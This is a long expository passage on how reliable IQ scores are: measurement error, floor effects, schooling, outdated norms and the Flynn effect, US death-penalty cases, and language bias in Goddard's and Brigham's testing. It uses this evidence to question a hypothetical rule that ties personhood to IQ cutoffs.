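IQ is one of the most reliable measures in psychology. The Psychological Corporation's *WISC–IV Technical Manual #2* (2003) gives a reliability of 0.97 for the overall score on the fourth edition of the Wechsler test for children. Many measures used in psychological research are much less reliable. For example, the ten-question paper-folding tests in Bates's *Is Trying Harder Enough?* (2025) had reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.67.

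However, the publisher calculated its figure mostly by splitting parts of the test in half and checking whether the same children did well on both halves. This shows how consistent the questions are within one sitting. A headache that lowers a child's results on both halves does not show up as error, so researchers must retest people on another day to detect it. Whitaker (2008), in *The stability of IQ in people with low intellectual ability*, notes that scores about a month apart correlated at 0.89 on the children's test and 0.91 on the Wechsler test for adults. Using those correlations instead of the split-half figures raises the SEM from 2.7 to 5.0 points for children and from 2.3 to 4.5 for adults.

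Grieder, Bünger and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites*, found a similar difference for the German version of the Stanford-Binet. Its reliability was 0.99 within one sitting and 0.94 when people retook it about three weeks later. Using the second figure instead of the first widened the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true score 95 times in 100, from 6 points to 14. For the longest version of another test, with 14 subtests, the interval widened from 8 points to 21.

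Whitaker also combined 18 studies in which 2,026 people with low IQs took a test twice. The two tests were 2.8 years apart on average, and the correlation between the overall scores was 0.82. Most people's scores changed by less than six points, but 14 per cent changed by ten or more.

From these results Whitaker calculated an SEM of 6.4 points, which is probably too high. He treated the SEM as the typical difference between a person's two scores, but both scores contain error, so that difference is about 1.4 times the SEM. With an SEM of 6.4, about 29 per cent of people's scores would have changed by ten points or more, twice as many as he found. He also used the general population's standard deviation of 15, while scores in these samples had one of about 10 to 12. An SEM of about 4.5 fits the changes he reports, which is still nearly double the 2.5 or so that he cites from the manuals.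 With an SEM of 4.5, the woman who scored 72 has a one in three chance of a true score of 70 or below, by the simplest calculation.

Some of the changes may have been real. A better school or diet could raise a child's ability over three years, and then the later score would be the better measure. If the changes were mostly error, the average of the two scores would be better. Whitaker thinks they were mostly error, because scores were no less stable in the studies with longer gaps, but he compared fewer than twenty studies and most were small. Scores on the less verbal half of the Wechsler tests also rose by 2.6 points on average, perhaps because people had practiced the tasks the first time, while overall IQ hardly changed.

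The Scottish Mental Surveys are the best-known evidence that differences in IQ can last for most of a lifetime. In 1932 Scotland tested nearly all its eleven-year-olds. More than sixty years later, researchers gave some of them the same test again, and those who had done well as children still tended to do well. People therefore largely keep their rank, but not necessarily their score. Breit, Scherrer and Preckel recommend analysing the two separately in *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores*. Even if childhood and adult scores had a correlation of 0.7, people who all got the same score at eleven would later have scores with a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. A government that based standing on IQ therefore could not rely on a single test taken at school.

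### Effort and examiners

A person may also get a low score because she did not try. For more than a decade, the main evidence about this was *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011), in which Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined the results of experiments that offered people rewards for doing well. The rewards appeared to raise IQ by 9.6 points on average, and by more among people who had initially scored low. An increase that large could move someone from 62 to just above a cutoff of 70.

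The authors retracted the article in May 2025. As Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) explains, they had included a 1978 paper by Stephen Breuning, a child psychologist, which reported that record albums, portable radios and other prizes raised IQ scores. Federal investigators concluded in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other research, and the journal eventually retracted the 1978 paper as well. Warne (2025), in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, writes that it supplied almost a quarter of the data in the 2011 analysis. (Warne had pressed for the corrections, and he is chief scientist at a company that offers an online IQ test.)

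Without Breuning's data, the estimated effect of rewards fell from 9.6 to 7.1 points. Duckworth and colleagues then adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find larger effects. The estimate fell to 2.4 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. They said a separate study in the 2011 article, which followed people over time, needed no correction.

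Newer experiments also suggest that rewards have a small effect on scores. Warne cites three studies by Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac, with 1,351 participants in total, in which payments raised scores by about 2.5 points. Bates later ran two more experiments, with 500 and 1,237 people. In the first, he offered a random half of the participants £2 if they improved on an earlier score. In both experiments, the incentive increased the effort people reported, but Bates found no statistically significant effect of effort on their scores. However, his estimate from the larger experiment was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect of effort.

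These results suggest that most adult volunteers already try fairly hard, but we can infer little from them about a child who is afraid of the examiner, or a man who does not understand why a stranger is asking him to arrange blocks. Someone who stands to gain from a low score may fail on purpose. Warne himself accepts that a bored person who answers at random will do very badly. So effort may have a small effect on average but a large effect on a particular person's score, and an examiner will find it hardest to judge effort in people who cannot explain what they are doing.

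Examiners make mistakes too. LoBello and Holley (1999) checked 121 records of a Wechsler test for young children that graduate students had given and scored. Every record contained at least one error, and 15 per cent had errors large enough to change the child's IQ category. More experienced examiners may do better. In *The exchangeability of brief intelligence tests for children with intellectual giftedness*, Irby and Floyd (2017) found that it made little difference which examiner tested a child, although short tests give an examiner fewer chances to make mistakes.

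### When two tests disagree

If two IQ tests each had a standard error of measurement of 3 points and measured the same ability on the same scale, only about one person in fifty would get scores more than ten points apart. Floyd, Clark and Shadish (2008), in *The Exchangeability of IQs*, studied schoolchildren and undergraduates and concluded that about one in four would. Random error of 3 points on each test cannot explain so many large gaps. Two tests could disagree this often and still have a correlation of about 0.83, so a strong correlation across a group gives little assurance that any one person's two scores will be close.

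For *Does IQ = IQ?* (2018), Hagmann-von Arx, Lemola and Grob gave five intelligence tests to 206 children aged 6 to 11. Scores on the tests correlated strongly and their averages differed little or not at all, but between 12 and 38 per cent of the children got significantly different scores on different tests. No particular test was responsible, and the researchers attributed the differences to unexplained error.

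Bünger (2020) found in *Assessments in school psychology* that the 95 per cent confidence intervals from two different tests overlapped only about 60 per cent of the time. If both tests measured the same ability and the intervals covered all the error, more than 99 per cent should have overlapped. Agreement was worse for people with very high or very low scores, who are also the most likely to need a diagnosis.

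One person can get two different IQ scores from a single sitting. The German Stanford-Binet has ten subtests, but an examiner who is short of time can estimate IQ from just two of them. Grieder and colleagues compared the two scores for 1,829 people and found that they differed by 8 points on average and by 38 at most. Both scores came from the same session, so a change of mood or examiner could not have caused the difference. The two-subtest score contains more random error and leaves out abilities that the other eight subtests cover.

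If a test gave everyone five points too many, officials could subtract five. Most disagreement between tests can't be corrected this way, because one child does better on the first test and another on the second. Irby and Floyd found that this kind of difference accounted for about a third of the variation in scores among the gifted children they studied. A rule could name one official test, as Fletcher named the Stanford-Binet, but people whose abilities happened to suit that test would then have an advantage. A rule that allowed several tests would leave some people with scores on both sides of the cutoff, a problem that American courts have faced in death-penalty cases.

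### Scores near 40 and 20

Errors are probably larger at the low scores that mattered to Fletcher. Whitaker (2010), in *Error in the estimation of intellectual ability in the low range*, points out that the Wechsler test makers divided their norm samples into age groups of 200. A group that size should contain about five people with an IQ below 70 and nobody below 55, so the test makers had to extrapolate. Some norms are also out of date, which adds a few more points of uncertainty.

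Whitaker describes a group of 16-year-olds in special education who took both the children's and the adult Wechsler tests. Their average IQ was 53 on the children's test and 65 on the adult test, and nobody knows which result was closer to the truth. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93, so the tests put the teenagers in almost the same order, but a rule with a cutoff at 60 would have treated many of them differently depending on which test they took.

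Whitaker combined the main sources of error into one range for each test. He concluded that a person's true IQ could be as much as 18 points above or 28 points below a low score on the adult test, and as much as 25 points above or 16 below one on the children's test. By these figures, a psychologist would need a measured score below 52 to be confident that an adult's true IQ was below 70.

These ranges are probably too wide. Whitaker added the error he found within one sitting to the error he found between sittings, which can count the same lucky guess twice. He then added most of the gap between the two Wechsler tests. He called the result tentative and offered a second calculation with milder assumptions, which put true ability no more than 8 points above or 18 below a score on the adult test. Test manuals typically suggest a margin of about 5 points either way.

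Suppose a man scores 45 on the adult test, just above Fletcher's upper line of 40. By Whitaker's narrower calculation, his true IQ could be anywhere from 27 to 53, so his personhood might or might not be in question. By the wider calculation, his true IQ could be anywhere from 17 to 63, which also extends below Fletcher's lower line of 20.

The minimum scores on many tests, called floors, also hide differences between people. On the Wechsler tests, each subtest score runs from 1 to 19, with an average of 10. Whitaker gives the example of a memory task for 16-year-olds, where a raw score of 18 earns the average 10 and a raw score of 10 earns a 2. Any raw score from 0 to 9 earns a 1, which probably overstates the ability of someone who gets nothing right. Whitaker and Gordon (2012), in *Floor effects on the WISC-IV*, gave the children's and adult tests to seventeen 16-year-olds in special education,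 and estimated that the floor may raise some low IQs on the children's test by several points.

In *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014) examined the Stanford-Binet results of 311 people with autism or fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. They chose people with an IQ below 70 and at least one subtest score at the floor, the lowest score the subtest can give. Among those with IQs in the 40s, 83 per cent of subtest scores were at the floor, compared with 20 per cent among those with IQs in the 60s. Other tests have the same problem. *Assessing general cognitive and adaptive abilities in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 17 studies, cites one in which 61 per cent of participants were at the floor of a nonverbal test.

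The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet offers an extended IQ that goes down to 10 instead of the usual 40, but the Sansone study casts doubt on using it to apply Fletcher's line at 20. In that study, 36 per cent of people scored exactly 10. The researchers concluded that the extended score was not a valid estimate in this range, because many of these people could do much more than a score of 10 suggested. It also predicted adaptive functioning, or how well people managed the demands of daily life, no better than the ordinary IQ did, with a correlation of 0.48 for both.

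Sansone and colleagues describe two people with identical IQ scores. Alex, a nine-year-old with autism, and Jake, a 19-year-old with fragile X syndrome, each had an ordinary IQ of 40 and an extended IQ of 10. But on a scale of adaptive functioning with an average of 100, Alex scored 61 and Jake scored 32. Both would have the same status under Fletcher's rule. Their ordinary IQs are not below 40, so their personhood would not be in question, but neither would count as a person if an official used the extended IQs, which come from the same answers on the same day.

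The researchers recovered some of the lost detail by measuring how far each raw score was from the average for the person's age. In one example, a ten-year-old earns 10 points on a reasoning subtest. Children of that age average 24.31, with a standard deviation of 3.37, so the child is 4.25 standard deviations below the average, while the usual table stops at 3. The new scores predicted vocabulary, reasoning and adaptive functioning somewhat better than the usual ones. But they still depend on norm samples with very few people at this level, and they are of little use for someone who gets every question wrong.

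Some people score so many zeros that the examiner cannot calculate an IQ. This happened to some of the boys in a study of fragile X syndrome, *Intragenic DNA methylation in buccal epithelial cells and intellectual functioning*, and the researchers gave them a default score of 40 for part of their analysis. That is a reasonable way to keep a child in a data set, but a court that did the same would place him exactly on Fletcher's upper line without having measured his intelligence.

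*Profile and development of adaptive behavior in adults with autism spectrum disorder* describes adults with profound intellectual disability who cannot name words or respond to simple spoken instructions. Psychologists find it virtually impossible to give them a standard IQ test. People like them are the most likely to fall below Fletcher's IQ cutoff of 20, but an examiner cannot tell from a failed session whether someone was unable to solve a puzzle or did not understand that he was supposed to try.

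## What schooling and outdated norms do to scores

An extra year of school can add a few points to a person's IQ score, and so can a test with outdated norms. Unlike random error, each effect tends to push a person's scores in the same direction at every sitting, so averaging repeated tests does not remove it.

### How much schooling raises scores

People who stay at school longer tend to have higher IQs, but the correlation alone doesn't show why. School might raise scores, children who already do well on tests might choose to stay longer, or a comfortable home might help with both. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) points out that childhood scores predict how far people go in education. This kind of selection therefore explains at least part of the correlation. To find out whether schooling also raises scores, researchers need to compare people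 whose schooling differed for reasons unrelated to their ability.

Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Local areas made the change at different times, in a more or less random order. Brinch and Galloway (2012) compared areas that had made the change with areas that had not, using the army test results of over 100,000 men aged about 19. They estimated that one extra year of schooling raised IQ scores by 3.7 points, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015).

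Many Norwegian pupils would have stayed for nine years anyway, so a plain comparison of average scores would have understated the effect. Brinch and Galloway dealt with this by a method called instrumental variables. In its simplest form, it divides the change in scores by the change in schooling:

effect of one year = change in average IQ ÷ change in average years of schooling

Suppose a reform lengthens the average pupil's schooling by 0.2 years and raises the average IQ by 0.74 points. The estimated effect of one extra year is then 3.7 points. This estimate is valid only if the reform affected scores solely through extra time at school. If the reform areas also hired better teachers, the estimate is too high. It also applies only to pupils who would have left early without the reform, and not, for example, to those who were always going to university.

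Researchers can also compare children using school-entry dates, because a child born just before the cut-off may start school a year earlier than a child born just after it, though they are almost the same age. In 1989, Cahan and Cohen used this difference to study more than 12,000 Israeli children aged about 10 to 12. A year of school raised scores on all twelve tests, by about twice as much as a year of age did. To separate the two effects, researchers work out how scores rise with age within each grade, then extend that trend past the cut-off date. The estimate is wrong if the trend changes past that date, and it is hard to check whether it does.

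In 2015 Carlsson and colleagues studied Swedish conscripts whose test dates were close to random, so men of the same age took the test with different amounts of schooling. Studies of Scandinavian conscripts have estimated the gain from each completed year of secondary school at nearly two to four points, according to *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?*.

When researchers have no school reform or cut-off date to study, they can compare people who had the same IQ in childhood but got different amounts of education. This method covers all levels of education, including university, but the people still chose how long to study. Someone who was more ambitious at 11 than a classmate with the same score might have gained more IQ points over the years with or without a degree.

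Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from studies of over 600,000 people. They grouped the estimates by method and found that schooling raised test scores in every group.

| Method | IQ points per extra year | After allowing for publication bias | Average age at the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling for earlier IQ | 1.2 | 1.1 | 63 |
| Reforms that changed the length of schooling | 2.1 | 1.4 | 48 |
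| School-entry cut-offs | 5.2 | 4.2 | 10 |

The cut-off studies probably give the highest figure partly because many of their tests covered reading, arithmetic and other material that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cut-off study that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. In the reform studies, however, the gain was about as large among 70-year-olds as among 18-year-olds.

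These figures do not show that ten more years of school would add ten times as much, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that tested whether the gains accumulate with each extra year. They also left out studies of people with neurodevelopmental disorders, so the estimates may not hold for many people with IQs near 70 and are almost no use for judging scores near Fletcher's lines at 40 and 20.

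Later work has cast doubt on the lowest of the three estimates because of random error in the first test. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110, and one goes to university. People with higher true scores are more likely to go, so the student's true score is probably a little higher than her classmate's, and she will probably do better on a later test even if university adds nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) allowed for this error and found a smaller effect of higher education than earlier studies had. The natural experiments on basic schooling do not have this weakness, and newer ones agree with the older results. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, applied the cut-off method to 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11 and found that two years of school affected their scores more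 than inequalities in family circumstances had since birth.

### General ability or particular skills

Schooling could raise scores by improving general ability, or by improving only some of the skills that tests sample. Psychologists can distinguish the two by comparing gains across tests. If schooling raised g by 0.2 standard deviations and did nothing else, scores on the four tests in the earlier invented table would rise in proportion to their loadings, by 0.16 for vocabulary, 0.14 for patterns, 0.12 for memory and 0.10 for speed. If vocabulary rose by 0.3 and speed did not change, the gain would be in particular skills.

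Ritchie, Bates and Deary studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten varied tests at about 70. People with more education did better at 70 than their childhood scores predicted, but the improvement was in particular skills, not in g, the general ability that affects performance across tests. This is the most direct evidence on whether education raises g, though it comes from one group of older people who had chosen how long to study.

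Other studies suggest that the gains are at least broad. In the reform studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined, each extra year of schooling raised scores by 2.3 points on tests of reasoning, memory and speed, which require little outside knowledge. Judd and colleagues found gains in working memory and reasoning as well as in knowledge. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) used changes in the school-leaving age to show that education improves navigation, which few schools teach. But schooling could improve many separate skills without raising g. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether g had risen, because most of the studies in their 2018 analysis looked at tests one at a time.

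Either result has a plausible explanation. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests that school may teach strategies and test-taking skills that help even on reasoning puzzles, or that its constant demands may strengthen memory and reasoning themselves. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025) compared British people just young enough to be kept at school until 16 by a 1972 reform with those just old enough to leave at 15. Scans decades later showed no difference in brain structure. This is weak evidence against a lasting change in general capacity, because people can learn a great deal without any change that such a scan would detect.

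If schooling raises the ability itself, tying standing to scores makes standing depend partly on access to school. *Early-life stature, preschool cognitive development, schooling attainment, and cognitive functioning in adulthood* reports that, among people followed from childhood in Brazil, Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa, those who reached a set level of schooling had adult IQs 9 to 16 points higher than those who did not. Part of that gap existed before they started school, but schooling still predicted adult IQ after the researchers adjusted for childhood IQ.

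Someone who thinks moral status depends on capacities could accept this result, because a capacity is just as real if a teacher helped to develop it. On this view, a person who reasons better has a higher status whatever the cause. A government that closed a village school would then lower the moral status of the children who lost it, and would have weaker duties towards them. Most people would say that these children have as strong a claim to a school as anyone, and that their lower scores are part of the harm.

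If schooling raises only the skills that tests reward, the score doesn't accurately measure the property that the rule is about. Two women might reason equally well about money, illness and their neighbours' motives, while one scores six points higher because three more years of school gave her more practice at answering questions on paper. An official couldn't correct for this by deducting two points for each year of school, because two points is an average and the gain may be larger for some people than for others. Binet tried to avoid the problem by leaving out tasks that required reading or writing, but the gains on reasoning and memory tests suggest that this is not enough.

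The distinction matters less if g is only an index, because improving enough of the skills it includes raises the index. A rule-maker would then have to justify including skills that improve mainly through practice at school.

### Rising scores and ageing norms

Average intelligence test scores rose through most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites two large meta-analyses that found a rise of about three IQ points a decade. The rate varies by place. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, mention countries that gained seven or eight points a decade, while *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* found a gain of about 1.4 among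 eleven-year-olds. Proposed causes include better nutrition, less lead in the blood, smaller families, familiarity with tests and longer schooling.

A rise of three points a decade comes to 30 points in a century. The Sixth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, observed in *Black v. Carpenter* (2017) that the average person of 1917 would score about 70 on today's norms. If scores were as spread out then as now, about one person in 44 would have scored below 40, Fletcher's upper line, instead of one in 32,000. It is hard to believe that so many people's personhood was in question in 1917. Either the trend doesn't extend back that steadily, or much of the rise was in something other than what makes someone a person.

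The pattern of gains also suggests that more than g was changing. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) examined American children's scores on successive versions of the Wechsler test and found that the size of the gain on each subtest did not follow its loading on g. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that overall scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened. People seem to have improved at some of the tasks but not at everything.

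The trend has stopped or reversed in several countries. A review cited in the Danish study found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1990s, then fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) describes two explanations that do not involve a loss of intelligence. Young men who rely on calculators get less practice at arithmetic, and a vocabulary test becomes harder as its words go out of use.

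Changes in the test cannot explain every decline, however. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that German pupils became worse at reasoning about shapes over those ten years. The researchers also found measurement invariance, meaning that pupils of equal ability had the same expected score whichever year they took the test. The decline therefore probably reflects a real change in that skill.

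When performance rises, a test with old norms gives people scores that are too high. Suppose the people in a norm sample average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen years later, a woman gets 32 points on the same test. The old norms give her an IQ of 100 + 15 × (32 − 50) ÷ 10, or 73. But the average has by then risen to 53 points, a gain of 0.3 IQ points a year. Norms from a new sample would give her an IQ of 100 + 15 × (32 − 53) ÷ 10, or 68.5. If a rule sets the cut-off at 70, the same answers would put her above it under the old norms and below it under the new ones.

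The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends correcting for outdated norms when a diagnosis of intellectual disability depends on an old test. The psychologist subtracts 0.3 points from the score for each year since the test maker collected the norms. This rate fit the evidence fairly well for decades, but it may now be too high for American adults. Winter and colleagues compared the scores of 186 people aged 16 to 90 who took both the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test, with norms from 2007 and 2008, and the fifth edition, with norms from 2023. Some took the old test first and others the new one, which balanced out most of the benefit of practice. The scores implied a gain of only 1.2 points a decade, and a second study, of 98 sixteen-year-olds, gave the same figure.

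Correcting by 1.2 points a decade lowers the woman's score of 73 to 71.2 instead of 68.5. The two corrections differ by less than the test's standard error of measurement, but they put her on opposite sides of 70.

A single rate may also be wrong for people with low scores. Winter and colleagues describe a study by Platt and colleagues (2019) in which more than 10,000 American teenagers took a short test of abstract reasoning. Scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. If that held for full IQ tests, old norms would make people with very low scores look less able than they are, and subtracting points would make the error worse. But another study of a Wechsler test for children found a rise only among those with low IQs. No correction is yet known to suit the people whose diagnosis depends on it.

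### Diagnoses in American schools

In 1991 a new edition of the Wechsler test for children replaced one with norms that were 19 years old. If norms go out of date by 0.3 points a year, scores should have dropped by 5.7 points. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003) found that children in American schools with IQs near or somewhat below 70 scored more than five points lower on the new edition, according to the Encyclopedia.com article *Flynn Effect*.

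A drop of that size changes many diagnoses. If all scores follow a bell curve and are 5.7 points too high, about 9 children in 1,000 score below 70, compared with about 23 in 1,000 under fresh norms. The real change in diagnoses was unlikely to match this exactly, because a diagnosis also requires limited adaptive functioning and psychologists may accept scores up to 75. But diagnoses did change in the same direction. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reports that the number of children schools classified as having an intellectual disability fell to its lowest near the end of a test's use and rose sharply when a harder test replaced it.

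A child could therefore lose or gain special help at school because of the year a psychologist tested her. The Death Penalty Information Center, summarising the same research, says the year of testing can also affect adults' disability benefits, recruits' chances of certain military careers, and whether a state may execute a prisoner.

### Courts and old scores

American states cannot legally execute people with an intellectual disability, and many use an IQ cutoff of about 70 as part of the definition. A prisoner who scored 73 on an old test therefore has good reason to ask a court to lower the score. Winter and colleagues write that courts have typically taken the Flynn effect into account since the Supreme Court created the exemption in 2002. But the judges in *Black v. Carpenter* saw no legal or scientific consensus that required them to lower scores.

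Byron Black killed a woman and her two daughters in Tennessee in 1988. He scored 73 on a Wechsler test in 1993 and 76 in 1997, and his experts argued that the scores should be lowered to 69 and to 70 or 71. Tennessee's rule changed during his appeals. In 2004 its highest court held that a score above 70 ruled out intellectual disability, but in 2011 it allowed experts to testify that a score was too high because of old norms or other errors. The Sixth Circuit still rejected Black's claim. He had to show that he was intellectually disabled before he was 18, and his lowest childhood score was 83. The judges noted that this score would still be 71 after subtracting eight points for measurement error and four for old norms.

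That was enough to decide the case, but two of the three judges went on to argue against correcting scores at all. If the Supreme Court had created the exemption in 1917, they wrote, and courts had subtracted points for the Flynn effect ever since, most people alive today would count as too disabled to execute. The judges were subtracting the points from the wrong score. An average person today would score about 130 on norms from 1917, which the correction would lower to 100. The same person would score 100 on current norms, and that score needs no correction. Used properly, the correction keeps the share of people below 70 about the same from one decade to the next. The third judge did not join this part of the opinion, and noted that other courts, including the Fourth Circuit in 2005, had treated the Flynn effect as an important consideration.

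Other federal appeals courts have considered the Flynn effect without adopting a fixed correction. *Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard* reports that the Eleventh Circuit considered it in the case of an Alabama prisoner named Ferguson but found no sign of low intellectual functioning before he was 18. In *Postelle v. Carpenter* (Tenth Circuit, 2018), a prisoner argued that his trial lawyer had failed him by not mentioning the Flynn effect. The majority rejected the claim, but a dissenting judge thought the omission had made the prisoner seem more able than he was.

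Psychologists also disagree about whether to adjust IQ scores in capital cases. An *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022), which a Florida prisoner's lawyers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court, includes articles by Leigh Hagan and colleagues against adjustment and a reply by Jack Fletcher and colleagues in favour. The Court has not settled the matter. It dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), a case about how judges should read IQ scores when a prisoner has several, without a ruling.

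The case for correcting old scores is strong where the law compares someone with other people of the same age today, as the usual definition of intellectual disability does. But a rule about moral status is supposed to depend on what an individual can do. Suppose a man scores 21 on an old test in its last year of use and 18 on its replacement, with no change in his abilities. Under Fletcher's rule, he goes from being questionably a person to not being one because other people have become better at the test.

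## What language and culture do to scores

Outdated norms compare a person with people of another time. A test can also compare her with people who grew up speaking another language, so her score depends partly on how well she knows that language. *Failures due to Language Deficiency*, a report from 1922, describes Marie, a seven-year-old whose kindergarten work was good enough for promotion to first grade. The Binet test gave her a mental age of three years and four months. By the old formula that is an IQ of 48, not far above Fletcher's upper line of 40. Marie could not name the parts of her body or understand the question about them. The examiner finally pointed to a button on her dress and asked if it was her nose, and Marie nodded. Her answer shows that she did not understand the question, so it is little evidence of how well she could reason.

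### How a question can measure the wrong thing

Vocabulary questions depend most obviously on language. Cárdenas (1995) points out that a test maker who uses them assumes everyone has met the words. A wrong answer suggests that someone failed to grasp or remember a word only if that assumption is true. A girl who speaks Spanish at home and English at school may know the word for a saucepan only in Spanish and the word for a fraction only in English. A vocabulary test in either language misses part of what she knows.

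Wordless puzzles can still depend on language if the examiner explains them aloud. Under a time limit, someone who translates each question in her head has less time to answer it. People also differ in how much they value speed. In *An Experimental Study of Speed and Other Factors in "Racial" Differences*, the psychologist Otto Klineberg compared Native American, Black and white children in the 1920s. He found that Yakima children in Washington State worked more slowly than white children but made fewer mistakes, so their rank depended on how much the scoring rewarded speed.

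Some question formats are familiar mainly to people who have been to school, where teachers often ask questions they already know the answer to. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan, many of whom had little or no schooling. He told them that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked what colour the bears there were. Many villagers replied that they had never been there and that he should ask someone who had. People with even a little schooling usually gave the expected answer. Luria concluded that schooling and collective farming had changed how people reasoned.

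Later researchers, notably Sylvia Scribner, who studied reasoning in West Africa, thought people who gave such answers were declining to accept a stranger's premises, not failing to reason from them. The villager's reply contains an argument. He speaks only about what he has seen, and he has not seen these bears, so he will not say what colour they are. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested this reading in Brazil in 2005. Adults without schooling reasoned much better from unfamiliar premises when the researchers set the problems in an imaginary place, where nobody could rely on experience. Luria's question had therefore partly measured whether people accepted the school examination rule of answering from the question alone.

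### Goddard at Ellis Island

The American psychologist Henry Goddard, who directed research at a training school for people with intellectual disabilities in Vineland, New Jersey, gave Binet's questions to newly arrived immigrants. His staff spent two and a half months in 1913 at Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour. He published the results four years later, and The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) summarised them for a wider public. ("Feebleminded" was then a general term for people with an intellectual disability.)

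A modern textbook caption, *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, repeats the best-known figures, that 80 per cent of the Hungarians, 79 per cent of the Italians and 87 per cent of the Russians were feebleminded. It leaves out how Goddard chose them. Government doctors had first removed everyone they recognised as mentally defective, and Goddard's staff then removed the people who were obviously intelligent. From those who remained, they tested 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians, including eight children. Because the sample excluded both groups, it cannot show what share of immigrants had a disability, and Goddard did not claim that it could. He did conclude that the immigrants he tested were of "surprisingly low intelligence".

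Goddard began with 30 adults whom a psychologist had tested in their own language. Three counted as normal, two as borderline and 25, or 83 per cent, as feebleminded. The Survey calls them Russians, but the number fits the Jewish group, which had 35 members, including five children. The other groups did about as badly through interpreters, and Goddard took this as a sign that interpreting had done little harm. But testing people in their own language removes only one obstacle, because they still have to answer questions written for French and American schoolchildren.

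Even Goddard found 83 per cent hard to accept. He dropped every question that fewer than three-quarters of the immigrants had passed, and built a new scale from the rest. More than 40 per cent of the Jewish group still failed, and he thought the new scale too lenient. For one of the dropped questions, people had to define common objects. Sixty per cent of the immigrants said that a horse is "to ride" or a fork "is to eat with", and got no credit, because the scoring required more than an object's use. For another, they had to draw a design from memory, though many had never held a pen or pencil.

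The immigrants' later lives could have provided a better check. Two years afterwards, Goddard's staff looked for fifty of them, found two and heard news of three others. All five were apparently doing well, but five is too few to support a conclusion. Goddard thought that deprivation might explain the low scores, in which case the immigrants' children would have nothing wrong with them. Deportations for feeblemindedness rose by about 350 per cent in 1913 and 570 per cent in 1914, compared with the previous five years. According to The Survey, his experiment had helped persuade the government's doctors that such cases were common.

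Some of those doctors were more careful. Kolb and Vonderlehr tested people applying to move to the United States because American standards, based mainly on schoolchildren, were not accurate enough. In *Irish Immigrants*, they called it an error to assume that a standard valid for children, or for one group of adults, would suit another group.

### The Army tests and Brigham

During the First World War, American psychologists tested recruits in large groups. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had helped to develop the tests, used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to argue that immigrants were becoming less intelligent. The Alpha test had eight parts, most of which required a man to read English. The Beta test had seven parts, including mazes, incomplete pictures and number codes, and examiners explained it in pantomime. Men who could not read English or who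 did badly on Alpha were supposed to take Beta. Those who did badly on Beta were supposed to take an individual test, but the examiners were often too busy to recall them.

Brigham put all the results on one scale, on which white recruits born in the United States averaged 13.77. Among those born abroad, the average rose with time spent in the country.

| Years in the United States | Average score | Share graded on Alpha |
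|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 11.41 | 19% |
| 6 to 10 | 11.74 | 26% |
| 11 to 15 | 12.47 | 41% |
| 16 to 20 | 13.55 | 66% |
| Over 20 | 13.82 | 73% |

An obvious explanation is that people do better on American tests the longer they live in America. Brigham instead thought each wave of immigrants had been born less intelligent than the one before. He argued that if English explained the rise, scores should have improved on Alpha but not on Beta, but they improved by about 1.1 points on both.

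This argument works only if experience makes no difference to Beta scores. But recruits who had lived longer in the United States had also had more time to get used to pencils, printed pictures and working under time limits. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later objected, in tutor2u's summary, that a man who did not know the objects in Beta's pictures could not say what was missing from them. Growing familiarity would therefore raise scores on both tests.

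The gains within each test also account for less than half of the overall rise. By Brigham's own figures, if the men who had been in the country for over twenty years had taken the different tests in the same proportions as the newcomers, they would have averaged about 12.2 instead of 13.8. Most of the rise is therefore associated with the growing share of men who took Alpha, and that share depended heavily on who could read English. Abler men may have learned English sooner, so the calculation does not show how much of the rise was due to language alone, but Brigham's comparison could not rule out language as a cause.

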